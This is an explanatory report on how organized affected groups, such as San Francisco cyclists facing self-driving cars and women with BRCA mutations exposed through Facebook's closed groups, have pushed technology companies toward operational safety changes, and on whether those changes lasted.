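# How organized affected communities have changed safety practices at technology firms

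## Pressure groups, technology firms and what counts as a safety change

Technology companies usually change their products for commercial reasons, but sometimes they do so because people whom a product has harmed, or could harm, have organized and demanded it. These people may be customers, workers who keep a service running, bystanders who share a street with a product, or relatives of someone who used it. An *affected community* is a set of such people acting through an organization that represents them, such as a union, a patients' association or a cycling campaign.

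Such groups rarely own shares in the company and cannot pass laws, so it is not obvious how they get results. The same question now arises at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Can people outside a company change how it operates, and does the change last once attention moves on?

### What counts as a change

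An *operational change* is a change in what a company does, such as a change to a setting, tool, driving rule or review step. Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city sidewalks, and blind pedestrians keep tripping over them. After an association of blind residents complains, the company pays the medical bills of three people who fell, publishes a statement on accessibility and sets up an advisory panel, but the robots drive as before. Six months later, an engineer alters the software so that every robot stops and sounds a tone when someone with a white cane comes near. Only the new software is an operational change. The payment may matter more to the people who fell, and the panel may have suggested the tone, but neither by itself changed what the robots do on the sidewalk.

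Companies under public pressure can respond with less than a change in practice. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, sorts their responses into concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. One common gesture is what McDonnell and King call a prosocial claim, in which the company advertises its commitment to widely shared values without addressing the complaint. This dilutes the bad publicity without admitting that the complaint has merit.

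### Seven routes to a company

A *route* is the way pressure reaches the company. Campaigns often use several at once.

| Route | What the company stands to lose | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Reputation, and perhaps customers and investors | Anyone with a credible account of a harm and a way to get it reported |
| Consultation | Little directly, beyond expert advice and a respected group's endorsement | Groups the company agrees to meet |
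| Lawsuit | Damages, legal costs, the secrecy of internal documents, control over its own conduct if a court orders a change | People who can show a legal injury, alone or as a class |
| Data-rights claim | Secrecy about how its systems treat people; compensation or fines | People whose personal data the company handles, where the law grants such rights |
| Union action | Labor, through a strike or a refusal to sign a contract | Workers, most easily those with a recognized union and a direct employer |
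| Regulator | Fines, a recall, permission to operate | Almost anyone can complain, but only the agency can act |
| New law | The freedom to choose its own practice | Groups that can win over legislators |

Lawsuits often end in a settlement, which may involve only money. An operational change won through a lawsuit will usually appear in the *injunctive terms*, the parts of a settlement or court order that require a party to do something or stop doing it.

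Data-rights claims, mainly a European tool, let people ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. People can also contest a *solely automated decision*, meaning one that seriously affects them and that the company made without meaningful human involvement. A single claimant learns only about their own file, but a union that gathers claims from hundreds of members can start to reconstruct how the system treats all of them.

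Union action puts less pressure on a technology company when a contractor employs the workers. Many technology companies give work to contractors known as *outsourcing vendors*, such as Sama and Majorel. These vendors often employ *content moderators*, who review posts, images and videos and remove those that break a platform's rules. A strike at a vendor hurts the platform only if the platform cannot easily move the contract elsewhere.

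Complaints to regulators are easy to file, and an announced complaint is poor evidence that the regulator will act. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,212 public allegations that nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) made against 287 listed companies between 2011 and 2022. All of them accused a company of misleading people about its environmental or social record. The NGOs announced a complaint to a regulator or government agency in 218 campaigns and plans to sue in 85. The researchers could connect only one enforcement action to an allegation in the sample, and they found no significant immediate rise in lawsuits. Their legal database draws only on English-language sources, and companies have reason to settle early, so some cases will be missing. A misleading label is also a weaker grievance than an injury, so the results may not carry over to complaints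 about injuries.

### Research on pressure without government

Research on these campaigns uses terms from the political economist David Baron. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) defines *private politics* as a strategic contest in which an activist presses a company directly to change how it operates, without help from legislators, courts or regulators. Public warnings and consultations fit this definition. Lawsuits, data-rights claims, regulatory action and new laws rely on state power, and union action falls somewhere between the two.

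Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, argues that activists with no legal power over a company can influence it because the public may support their cause. His favorite example is Brent Spar, an oil storage facility that Shell UK planned to sink in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists landed on it in April 1995 with nine journalists. By June a boycott had cut sales at German Shell stations by 20 to 30 percent, and Shell UK abandoned the plan that month. Shell was a good target because drivers could easily fill up at another brand. Yielding to pressure does not necessarily make a company's practices safer, and Shell maintained that studies favored disposal at sea.

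Baron therefore advises activists to choose an issue that people can grasp at once and find morally troubling, and a company that sells to consumers who can easily switch, which makes machine-tool makers less vulnerable. Companies that have cultivated a virtuous image are also easier to pressure. After BP presented itself as the green oil company, Greenpeace campaigners held it to that image over drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge, and in November 2002 BP left the lobbying group that was pressing for the drilling. So although a pledge is not an operational change in itself, campaigners can use it later to put pressure on the company.

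The success of consultation may depend on threats from other groups. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models two activists, one who threatens a campaign that would harm a company and one who offers expertise and legitimacy. In the model, the greater the threat from the confrontational activist, the harder companies compete to work with the cooperative one. When a company credits a change to friendly dialogue, it is therefore worth checking whether another group was threatening it at the time.

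The economist Albert Hirschman had drawn a simpler distinction in 1970. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain and try to change things, which he called *voice*. In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that exit generally requires no sacrifice unless people feel loyal, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. *Exit strategies*, in strategy+business, quotes his point that people who cannot exit have only voice. Many affected communities are in that position, including pedestrians who encounter a company's robots but are not its customers.

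That looks like a serious handicap on Baron's checklist, since people who buy nothing cannot take their business elsewhere. Research by Brayden King, who studies social movements and corporations at Northwestern University, suggests it may matter less than it seems. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), research assistants searched five national American newspapers for every article from 1990 to 2005 containing the word "boycott", and kept the boycotts aimed at publicly traded corporations. They found 133 boycotts against 189 corporate targets. About a quarter drew a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

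King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a great deal of media attention, and that the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined. Lost revenue seems to matter little. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research for *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott barely affects sales, and that media coverage predicts success better than the number of petition signatures or consumers mobilized. In the 2011 data, large, established organizations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements all brought more coverage. Communities can use any of these even if their members buy nothing from the company.

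King's figure of one quarter may not apply to technology safety, for two reasons. Only 9 percent of the boycotts he studied concerned problems with a consumer product, while 23 percent arose from religious grievances, and pulling an offensive advertisement is much easier than redesigning a machine. The data also end in 2005, and by 2017 King wondered whether the number of boycotts was diluting their effect and thought that some companies might do better to wait for the news to move on.

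Newer studies use much larger samples. In Brendel and colleagues' data, companies answered an allegation in the press only 10 percent of the time and conceded anything 4 percent of the time. These figures are far below King's, partly because Brendel and colleagues counted only conceding statements made within two months, while King counted concessions of any kind. The sampling probably matters too. King's boycotts had all appeared in a national newspaper, whereas the newer data came from NGOs' websites and press releases and may include campaigns the press ignored.

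Companies sometimes changed their practices without saying so publicly. After NGOs accused companies of misleading claims about climate change, the companies' direct emissions fell by about 12 percent relative to companies that had never faced such an accusation. But emissions elsewhere in their supply chains rose by almost enough to offset the cut, so the companies appear to have shifted emissions to their suppliers. Much of both the cut and the shift came from companies with many shareholders bound by responsible-investment codes, so the NGOs may have worked partly by prompting investors to act.

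A campaign's timing also affects its influence on a company. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2024), in *NGO Activism*, examined about 2,500 campaigns against American companies. NGOs were five to six times more likely to campaign in the week of a company's annual shareholder meeting than in other weeks. Those campaigns won news coverage and donations but had little immediate effect on the company, because shareholders had already cast most of their votes. Earlier campaigns raised support for shareholder proposals, and improvements in the companies' environmental and social scores followed. Campaigns about six months before the meeting also led more shareholders to settle with management and withdraw their proposals, according to ProMarket's *NGOs Seek Exposure First to Influence Corporate Boardrooms* (2026).

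This is in slight tension with King's emphasis on media coverage. The studies measured different outcomes, since King counted concessions to boycotters and Fioretti and colleagues followed shareholder votes and ratings. A reasonable reading of both is that publicity helps most before the company has decided what to do.

### Tests for cause and durability

*Attribution* is the judgement that a group's pressure caused a change the company would not otherwise have made. Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to overrate. A change made before a campaign cannot be its result unless the company saw the campaign coming, and a change made afterward may have been in preparation before the campaign began. A close match between the demand and the change is stronger evidence. If a cycling group complains about how self-driving cars turn across bike lanes, it has a good claim to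 have caused a new rule for those turns, but a much weaker claim to have caused a general fall in collisions.

A company's own account can help show whether a pressure group influenced a safety change, but it isn't fully reliable. An internal document that names the group is strong evidence. A press release thanking "stakeholders" is weak evidence, because the company benefits from looking responsive. Denial or silence doesn't rule out the group's influence, since a company that admits it gave way may invite another campaign, and most of the companies that NGOs accused of misleading claims made no public reply.

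A safety change that follows a campaign may have other causes. A regulator may have been about to act, a competitor may have made the same change, or the old practice may have become expensive. Large studies address this by comparison. Brendel and colleagues compared accused companies with companies that had never faced an accusation, but caution that they had no outside shock to separate cause from coincidence. Fioretti and colleagues found something closer to such a shock in an annual index that ranks fashion companies on transparency. The index's release date is set by the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse, so how near it falls to any company's shareholder meeting is nearly accidental. The effects of timing were similar in that study. A single campaign against one technology company offers no such experiment, so any judgment about whether it caused a change will nearly always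 be a matter of degree.

A *lasting change* is one still in force and observed in late 2026, at the same company or at others that took it over. Whether a change lasts depends largely on who can enforce it. A court can enforce an order, a union a contract, and an agency a rule. A voluntary change has no such enforcer, and a company can reverse a software setting in an update that nobody outside notices. King (2021) argued the opposite side to Soule in slides of the same title. He pointed out that activist groups have limited means of monitoring companies, and concluded that they need a third party, perhaps the state, to regulate and enforce.

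A change must also survive reorganization. The company in the robot example might sell its fleet to a rival whose software has no white-cane rule, hand operations to a vendor, or replace the robot with a new model untested near blind pedestrians. The company would not have formally broken its promise, but people would still trip. Companies that shifted emissions to their suppliers created the same problem on a larger scale. For the same reason, a change at a platform does little for workers if the platform's vendors do not follow it.

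Well-documented cases also over-represent successes. Journalists write about campaigns that won, and lawyers and organizers have reason to publicize them, while a group that gave up after a few letters leaves almost no record. Baron observed that people generally remember the boycotts that worked, and complete records would probably show that most fail. King acknowledged that his newspaper search must have missed some boycotts, so even his rate of one in four covers only campaigns that received national coverage.

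Some influence also goes unrecorded. Baron compares it to the presidential veto. Presidents veto few bills, partly because Congress rewrites bills to avoid a veto, and many companies likewise change their practices early to avoid becoming targets. No campaign follows, and nobody credits the activists. Because known cases leave out these early concessions and any unrecorded failures, they can show how a route works and what it tends to produce, but not how likely the next group is to succeed.

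## Cyclists and self-driving cars

In the 2010s several companies began testing self-driving cars on American streets, usually with a *safety driver*, a person behind the wheel who can take over when the software makes a mistake. Cyclists share those streets but are not the cars' customers, and they have tried to influence the companies in two ways. In 2016 a local group in San Francisco publicly warned people about Uber's cars. In 2021 a national group, the League of American Bicyclists, began instead to advise developers on how a car should behave around a bike.

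### Uber's right turns in San Francisco

In December 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber gave demonstration rides in its self-driving Volvos to people it hoped to impress. One of them was Brian Wiedenmeier, executive director of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, a membership group that campaigns for safer cycling. During his ride through the South of Market district on December 12, he twice saw his car and the one ahead of it turn right by cutting across a bike lane. In the coalition's *A Warning to People Who Bike*, he called this maneuver, known as a *right hook*, one of the primary causes of serious and fatal collisions between cars and cyclists.

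On a street with a bike lane along the right curb, a cyclist may be riding straight ahead, slightly behind a car in the traffic lane. If the car turns right from that lane, it can cut across the bike lane just as the cyclist reaches the corner, and the cyclist hits the side of the car or ends up in front of it. To prevent this, a human driver has to look back over the right shoulder, into an area the mirrors often miss, while also watching the corner ahead.

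California deals with the problem by making drivers merge into the bike lane before they turn right. The car and the bike cross paths earlier, while both are heading in nearly the same direction, and the driver can wait for a gap as in any lane change. By the time the car reaches the corner, it is in the bike lane and the cyclist is behind it or passing on its left, so there should be nobody on its right to hit.

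Wiedenmeier explained the danger to Uber's policy and engineering staff, who told him they would work on it. He had some reason to expect Uber to listen, since the coalition had advised the company that fall on training videos for its human drivers, and the coalition's safety curriculum for professional drivers covered this turn. On Wednesday, two days after his ride, Uber began carrying passengers in the cars. Nobody at the demonstration had told him a launch was coming. He published his warning that week, with a petition demanding that Uber fix the turns immediately.

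*Uber's Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Threat to Bicyclists* (Korosec, 2016) reported that an Uber spokeswoman acknowledged to The Guardian that a programming problem caused the illegal turns and said engineers were working on it. In the meantime, Uber had told its safety drivers to switch off self-driving mode when they approached a right turn on a street with a bike lane.

That instruction was an operational change, and the coalition has a strong claim to have caused it. Wiedenmeier had complained about right turns across bike lanes, and Uber changed what its drivers did at those turns. It is less clear which kind of pressure worked. His public warning already mentions the instruction, so the petition that came with it was too late to be the cause, unless he added that passage later. His private complaint had not been enough to delay the launch. Most likely, the complaint became more urgent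 once the cars were carrying passengers on the streets and journalists were paying attention.

The change was also small. It applied to the people supervising the cars, and engineers were still working on the software on December 20. Cyclists could not easily confirm that drivers were following the instruction. As Streetsblog San Francisco's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Already Endangering Pedestrians, Bicyclists* pointed out at the time, it is hard to tell from the street whether a car is driving itself.

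Meanwhile, Uber was in a separate dispute with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which requires a permit for testing self-driving cars. Uber didn't have one. The day before the launch, the DMV announced that twenty manufacturers had obtained permits and that "Uber shall do the same." Uber replied that the rule did not apply, because a person was always monitoring the car. After the launch the DMV ordered it to stop, and Uber refused. When a video showed one of its cars running a red light in front of a pedestrian, Uber blamed the safety driver. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona.

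The coalition got Uber to instruct its safety drivers to handle right turns themselves. The DMV removed the cars because Uber lacked a permit, an objection it had raised before the coalition went public. Uber obtained the permit the following March. The stories about bike lanes and red lights may have made it easier for officials to act firmly, but they were not the legal grounds. If Uber had applied for the permit in November, the cars would probably have stayed, with human drivers handling the right turns.

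Not all cyclists elsewhere agreed that Uber's turn was wrong. Oregon law requires it, according to BikePortland's *In SF, Uber’s robot cars follow Oregon law*. Drivers there must stay out of the bike lane until the intersection, then yield to anyone in it before turning across it. The rule was criticized in 2007, when right-turning vehicles killed two Portland cyclists within two weeks. Roger Geller, the city's bicycle coordinator, defended it. He accepted that having drivers merge into the bike lane before turning takes them out of the path of cyclists going straight. But he thought merging suited fit, confident riders and would make most people uncomfortable, because it invites cars into the only part of the road reserved for bikes. He preferred the Dutch practice of keeping cars and bikes apart. By 2014 the city was less sure. It replaced the bike lane at one intersection with a lane shared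 by cars and bikes, and the engineer in charge said it was not yet clear whether that was safer.

The coalition got Uber to follow California's rule, but that doesn't show that the rule is the safest one for a machine. The case for merging rests partly on what human drivers fail to see behind them, and a self-driving car has sensors facing in every direction. If its software reliably yielded to cyclists, the Oregon turn might be safe. But Uber's engineers had already conceded that their software was faulty, and cyclists in San Francisco expected cars to turn the way California drivers do. Wiedenmeier could also make a much simpler argument by citing the law than by debating street design.

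### The crash in Tempe

Uber continued testing in Arizona, which did not require a permit like California's. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of its cars, in self-driving mode, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The Sierra Club's *Self-Driving Cars Don't See Cyclists Either* relayed an early explanation from The Information, which reported that Uber had concluded the software was set to ignore supposed false alarms, such as a plastic bag floating over the road.

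The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published a fuller account in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path afresh, so it never recognized that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid stopping for false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and inadequate safety culture.

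These findings make the San Francisco remedy look weaker, since it depended entirely on safety drivers doing as Uber told them. Taking the wheel before a turn is easier than watching an empty road for hours in case of an emergency, but both require the company to make sure its drivers are paying attention, and Uber did not do this in Arizona.

Uber suspended its tests after the crash and resumed them on a small scale that December. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a self-driving company that later focused on trucks. The change the coalition had won applied in San Francisco for only about a week, and by early 2021 Uber had no self-driving cars of its own.

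### Six guidelines from Argo and the League

In December 2021, Argo AI, a Pittsburgh developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, published six guidelines for driving around cyclists. Argo wrote them with the League of American Bicyclists, which explained how cyclists typically behave and encounter cars. *Argo AI releases guidelines for autonomous vehicle interactions with cyclists* (Butcher, 2021) gives the guidelines in full.

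Self-driving software detects what is around the car, predicts where each object will go, and then decides how to drive. The guidelines cover all three stages and testing. The last column below describes what a cyclist or campaign group could check without the company's help.

| Guideline | Stage | What it demands | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyclists are a distinct class of object | Detection | Tell cyclists apart from pedestrians and scooter riders, at any angle or speed, on anything from a recumbent to a bike with a trailer | Very little |
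| 2. Expect typical cyclist behavior | Prediction | Use forecasting models made for cyclists, and consider several paths a rider might take, such as a swerve around an opening car door | Very little |
| 3. Map bike lanes and local laws | Prediction and driving | Put bike lanes and state and local cycling law into the car's maps, and keep a safe distance from the lane | Whether cars obey local rules, including those on turning |
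| 4. Drive consistently and understandably | Driving | Pass only if the car can keep a suitable speed and at least the legal gap throughout; follow far enough back to react if a rider falls; signal clearly | Passing gaps, following distances and signals |
| 5. Slow down when uncertain | Driving | Reduce speed, and where possible leave more room, when a cyclist's intentions are unclear | Whether a car slows, but not what its software was unsure of |
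| 6. Test cyclist scenarios continuously | Testing | Run virtual and physical tests focused on cyclists in every phase of development | Only what the company publishes |

Whether or not they were written with Tempe in mind, some of these guidelines address ways that Uber's cars had already failed. A car that followed the third would have accounted for the fact that drivers merge into the bike lane before a right turn in California but not in Oregon. The second lists walking a bicycle, which is what Herzberg was doing, as a typical behavior. Under the fifth, a car that could not classify her should have slowed down.

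They contain almost no numbers, though. They require a passing gap of at least the legal minimum, but otherwise only "adequate" following distances and "appropriate" speeds. Two companies' cars could therefore behave quite differently around cyclists, and both companies could claim in good faith to comply.

It is also hard to identify anything Argo did differently because of the League. Butcher describes the guidelines as ones Argo already "applies", so at least some of them probably recorded existing practice. Ken McLeod, the League's policy director, praised Argo's "proactive approach" but did not mention any feature added at cyclists' request. The League may well have corrected the engineers' assumptions in private.

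At Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, most of the relevant practices came first. Waymo's *Safely sharing the road with cyclists* (2016) says that its cars already recognized cyclists as unique users of the road. WGBH's *Bikes may have to talk to self-driving cars for safety's sake* (2017) reports that the cars usually gave bikes three feet when passing, in line with state laws, and waited behind if they could not. In June 2021, six months before Argo published anything, Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) discussed the variety of cyclists' behavior, including riding between lanes and against traffic.

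The guidelines could still be useful as a public standard, which campaigners can quote to a company that falls short. That depends on companies adopting the standard and staying in business, and two of the first three to adopt it have closed. Argo closed in October 2022, less than a year after publishing the guidelines, when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

The League of American Bicyclists then issued its own version, *Autonomous Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction Guidelines* (2023). According to its catalogue entry, the document sets out six guidelines and describes how Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, "endorses and meets them". In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The victim was not a cyclist, and the crash doesn't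 show that Cruise had broken the guidelines. But California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, which ended whatever Cruise had been doing for cyclists.

That left Waymo, whose cars League leaders rode in and cycled alongside in Los Angeles. Executive director Bill Nesper was surprised by how quickly he came to trust the technology. Waymo became a partner of the League and backed its work on the guidelines, but its wording was looser than Cruise's. Waymo's *Advocacy Meets Innovation* endorses the League's "efforts to promote AV-Cyclist safety" and calls the guidelines a roadmap for developers and regulators, without promising to meet each one. A Waymo engineer credits cyclists and pedestrians with helping to develop safety features, which is some evidence of influence, but the engineer names no group or particular change.

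The San Francisco coalition was already advising Uber when Uber launched cars that made the turn its own training material warned against. The League, by contrast, has kept good relations with three companies in a row, and can point to published guidelines but not to a specific change in how a car drives. Waymo now deals with both kinds of group in Baron's model, with the League as a cooperative national partner and the San Francisco coalition as a confrontational local group. Nothing public shows that Waymo sought the League's partnership because of the coalition, but the partnership is useful to a company facing complaints from cyclists.

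### How often Waymo's cars injure cyclists

Waymo publishes better injury data than any of its competitors. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo counts 9 crashes in which a cyclist and one of its cars collided and an injury was reported. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 65, which makes the reduction 86 percent. Three months earlier, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported a reduction of 84 percent.

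The count of 9 comes from crash reports that Waymo must file under federal rules with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator. It includes every crash with an alleged injury, whoever was at fault, so it would cover a crash like the one in Miami Beach in July 2026, when a driver making a U-turn knocked a cyclist down and sent the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report.

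Waymo's researchers base the estimate of 65 on police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary widely within a city. Then they raise the number of injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent are never reported to the police.

That last adjustment is the easiest to challenge, since it is a national estimate and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. Without it, the expected number of cyclist crashes would fall to roughly 44, but the reduction would still be about 80 percent. Chance adds about as much uncertainty, because a count of 9 is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17, which would put the reduction between roughly 74 and 94 percent.

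*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers read the company-written account of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and counted those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. The figure covers crashes of every type, not just those involving cyclists, and the mileage data come from Waymo.

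The crash accounts that companies write have gaps. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the federal reports from all self-driving operators and compared the written accounts with the boxes companies filled in on the same form. In at least 237 of 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, the written account did not mention the police. In at least 18 of 241 injury crashes, it did not mention the injury. Waymo's cyclist figures rely on the form's injury field, so these omissions do not distort the count, but they make it harder for outsiders to learn how a crash happened.

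On this evidence, Waymo's cars very probably injure cyclists much less often per mile than human drivers do. This can't be credited to the League's guidelines, because Waymo's cars have also cut crashes with pedestrians, with motorcycles and with other cars at intersections by 80 percent or more, which a cause specific to cyclists would not explain. The comparison also provides little evidence about curbside stops, the riskiest part of a taxi's work. Its benchmark is all drivers, not taxis, which stop at the curb far more often than private cars, and it excludes any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as one where a cyclist swerves around a stopped car and falls.

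### Bike lanes and car doors

Cyclists' current complaints are mostly about self-driving cars stopping in bike lanes. In 2026 Christopher White, who now runs the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, said that Waymos "pull over into bike lanes all the time" to pick up and drop off passengers. He called this illegal and unsafe, and said the companies defended it as normal practice that customers expect. The cycling news site road.cc reported an allegation that Waymo had told campaigners it was "too high a bar" to expect its cars to stay out of bike lanes. Waymo denied this and told the site that its cars take the safest action available and often circle the block to find a good place to stop.

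A car in the bike lane forces cyclists out into traffic. It can also lead to *dooring*, in which someone opens a car door into a passing cyclist. In February 2025 a passenger leaving a Waymo in San Francisco opened a door into Jenifer Hanki, who was thrown against a second Waymo. She sued Waymo and Alphabet that June, alleging brain and spine injuries. She claims that Safe Exit, a Waymo feature that warns passengers when a cyclist is approaching, failed. Futurism reported her allegation that both cars had pulled into the bike lane, but in a crash report to NHTSA that appears to describe the same collision, Waymo said the bike lane was between the two cars.

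In March 2026, a Waymo passenger in San Francisco doored a cyclist. The car was waiting in traffic at a red light when the passenger opened the right rear door as the cyclist came up the bike lane beside it. The report filed with NHTSA lists a minor injury. Keeping cars out of bike lanes would not have prevented this dooring. Waymo describes Safe Exit as an alert for drop-offs, so it may not have been designed for passengers who get out at a light.

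None of Argo's six published guidelines covers where a car may stop for passengers or how to keep its doors from hitting cyclists. The closest is the third, on keeping a safe distance from the bike lane. Argo's engineers and the League concentrated on how a car drives, which was reasonable in 2021, when most self-driving cars were still test vehicles. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers, and stopping has become a separate safety problem. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that also found close calls with cyclists and pedestrians, which injury figures don't include.

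The coalition is asking for more than it did in 2016. Uber gained nothing when its cars turned incorrectly, and it could tell drivers to take over without inconveniencing customers. If White is right, Waymo's cars stop in bike lanes because passengers want to get out there, and a stricter rule would mean longer walks for passengers and more circling by the cars. One of the company's policy managers, a cyclist who campaigns for safer streets in Oakland, wrote in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo speaks* (2026) that with bike lanes, curb space and parking "there is rarely a perfect solution." Waymo's low injury rate also gives it a good answer to critics, which Uber lacked.

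### Who checks

Nobody outside the companies appears to check whether they follow the guidelines. Neither Argo's text nor Waymo's account of its partnership with the League provides for inspections or penalties. A company's endorsement is therefore a self-assessment backed by the League's reputation. Police and regulators can act when a car breaks traffic law, but much of what the guidelines cover, such as how software classifies a rider, is not in traffic law.

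Crash reporting is mandatory, but Teoh and colleagues note that no national rule requires companies to disclose how many miles they drive. Waymo does so voluntarily and could stop at any time. Its competitors publish little or nothing, so nobody can calculate how many cyclists their cars injure per mile.

New technology is no easier for outsiders to judge. In July 2026 Waymo applied for a patent on a system that reads body posture to detect when a cyclist is falling, so that the car can brake or swerve, according to road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026). This would go further than the fourth guideline, which only requires a car to follow far enough back to react. But companies patent many things they never use, and a cyclist riding in front of a Waymo cannot tell whether the car has the feature.

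The League does not think voluntary guidelines are enough. McLeod used Waymo's announcement of the partnership to call for regulation that holds every company to the same high minimum safety standard.

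## Women with BRCA mutations and Facebook's private groups

Inherited mutations in two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Andrea Downing, who worked in technology in San Francisco, learned at 25 that she had a BRCA1 mutation. It gave her up to an 87 percent chance of breast cancer and up to a 60 percent chance of ovarian cancer, according to *This breast cancer advocate says she discovered a Facebook flaw*, a CNN report carried by KVIA. In 2012 she joined BRCA Sisterhood, a Facebook support group that two women had started three years earlier, and became one of its administrators. Members traded advice and posted photographs of their mastectomies.

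The group admits only women with mutations linked to hereditary cancer, and Facebook requires people to use their full names. As Cancer Today points out, a list of its members is therefore a list of named women with particular inherited mutations, including members who never post. The list shows that these women are at high risk of cancer, though not that any of them has it, and suggests that their relatives may be at high risk too. American law bars employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, but in many states life, disability and long-term care insurers may use it to set prices or turn people away.

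### What a closed group left open

In early 2018 Facebook groups could be public, closed or secret. BRCA Sisterhood was closed, which many members took to mean private. The digital-rights organization EFF had warned in a guide to Facebook groups that closed groups hid less than people might expect.

| Type of group | Could outsiders find it by searching? | Could they see the members? | Could they read the posts? |
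|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed, before late June 2018 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closed, after the change | Yes | Only administrators and moderators | No |
| Secret | No | No | No |

The women could have made their group secret, but then others who had just learned they had a mutation could not have found it by searching. The women would also have had only 24 hours to reverse the change, the limit Facebook set for groups with 5,000 or more members that moved to a more private type.

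Anyone could already scroll through the names in a closed group, but Grouply.io, a Chrome extension, let users collect them in bulk. It went through the member list, collected profile details such as employer, city and email address, and saved everything for the user to download. Its makers were selling to marketers and called Facebook groups a "goldmine" on their website, according to HuffPost (2018).

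It is not entirely clear how easily a stranger could download the member list. According to online guides cited by Gizmodo, users of the extension had to join a group before they could download its list. If so, a marketer would first have needed approval from BRCA Sisterhood's administrators. But The Verge's *Facebook changes privacy settings after outing members* describes another way to download lists in bulk, using a group's ID number. Facebook also acknowledged to CNN that outside developers had been able to get the member lists of all closed groups. The administrators' screening was therefore probably not much of a barrier.

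### From discovery to a new setting

Downing began looking into Facebook's developer tools in early 2018, after news broke that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. In March she found that she could download her own group's membership. She took this to Fred Trotter, a founder of the health-data company CareSet Systems who had done cybersecurity work for the Air Force. In April he used the extension himself and came away with more than 10,000 names, most of them with an email address, city and employer, as Eddy, in *Facebook charged with misleading users on health data visibility*, reported. (Press reports that summer put the group at 9,000.)

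Trotter advised Downing to tell Facebook privately before telling anyone else. Security researchers call this *responsible disclosure*, and it lets a company fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. On May 29 they sent Facebook a 30-page report on the flaw, which they named a Strict Inclusion Closed Group Reverse Lookup, or SICGRL. "Strict inclusion" means that a group admits only people who have something in common, such as a mutation. A reverse lookup starts with that shared trait and finds the people who have it. They warned in the report that the flaw could lead to deaths. They feared, for example, that a government that criminalizes homosexuality could identify the members of a gay support group.

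Facebook replied on June 20 that it did not consider this a privacy or security concern. It said people who worried about others seeing their membership could use secret groups or "simply not use the Groups product". In Hirschman's terms, Facebook was recommending exit to people who felt they could not leave. Downing wrote the following year in *Our Cancer Support Group On Facebook Is Trapped* that the group had built up ten years of work on the site, and that patients have to go where other patients are.

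The patients objected to the reply on June 26. Three days later, members discovered that outsiders could no longer see who belonged to the group, a change Facebook had not announced. Trotter and a group member started talking to journalists only then, because the flaw was no longer easy to exploit on a large scale. The date of the objection comes from Gizmodo, and the others come from the patients' later complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, as summarized in an article reposted in *Congress Scrutinizes Facebook Health Data Privacy Complaint* (Winant, 2019). By the time CNBC's investigation appeared in July, the extension was gone too, after Facebook sent its makers a cease-and-desist letter.

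### Was there a loophole?

Facebook told The Verge that "there was not a privacy loophole." It told CNBC that it had changed the setting because of "several factors" and that BRCA Sisterhood was not one of them. Facebook has much better evidence that there was no loophole than that the group was not a factor in the change.

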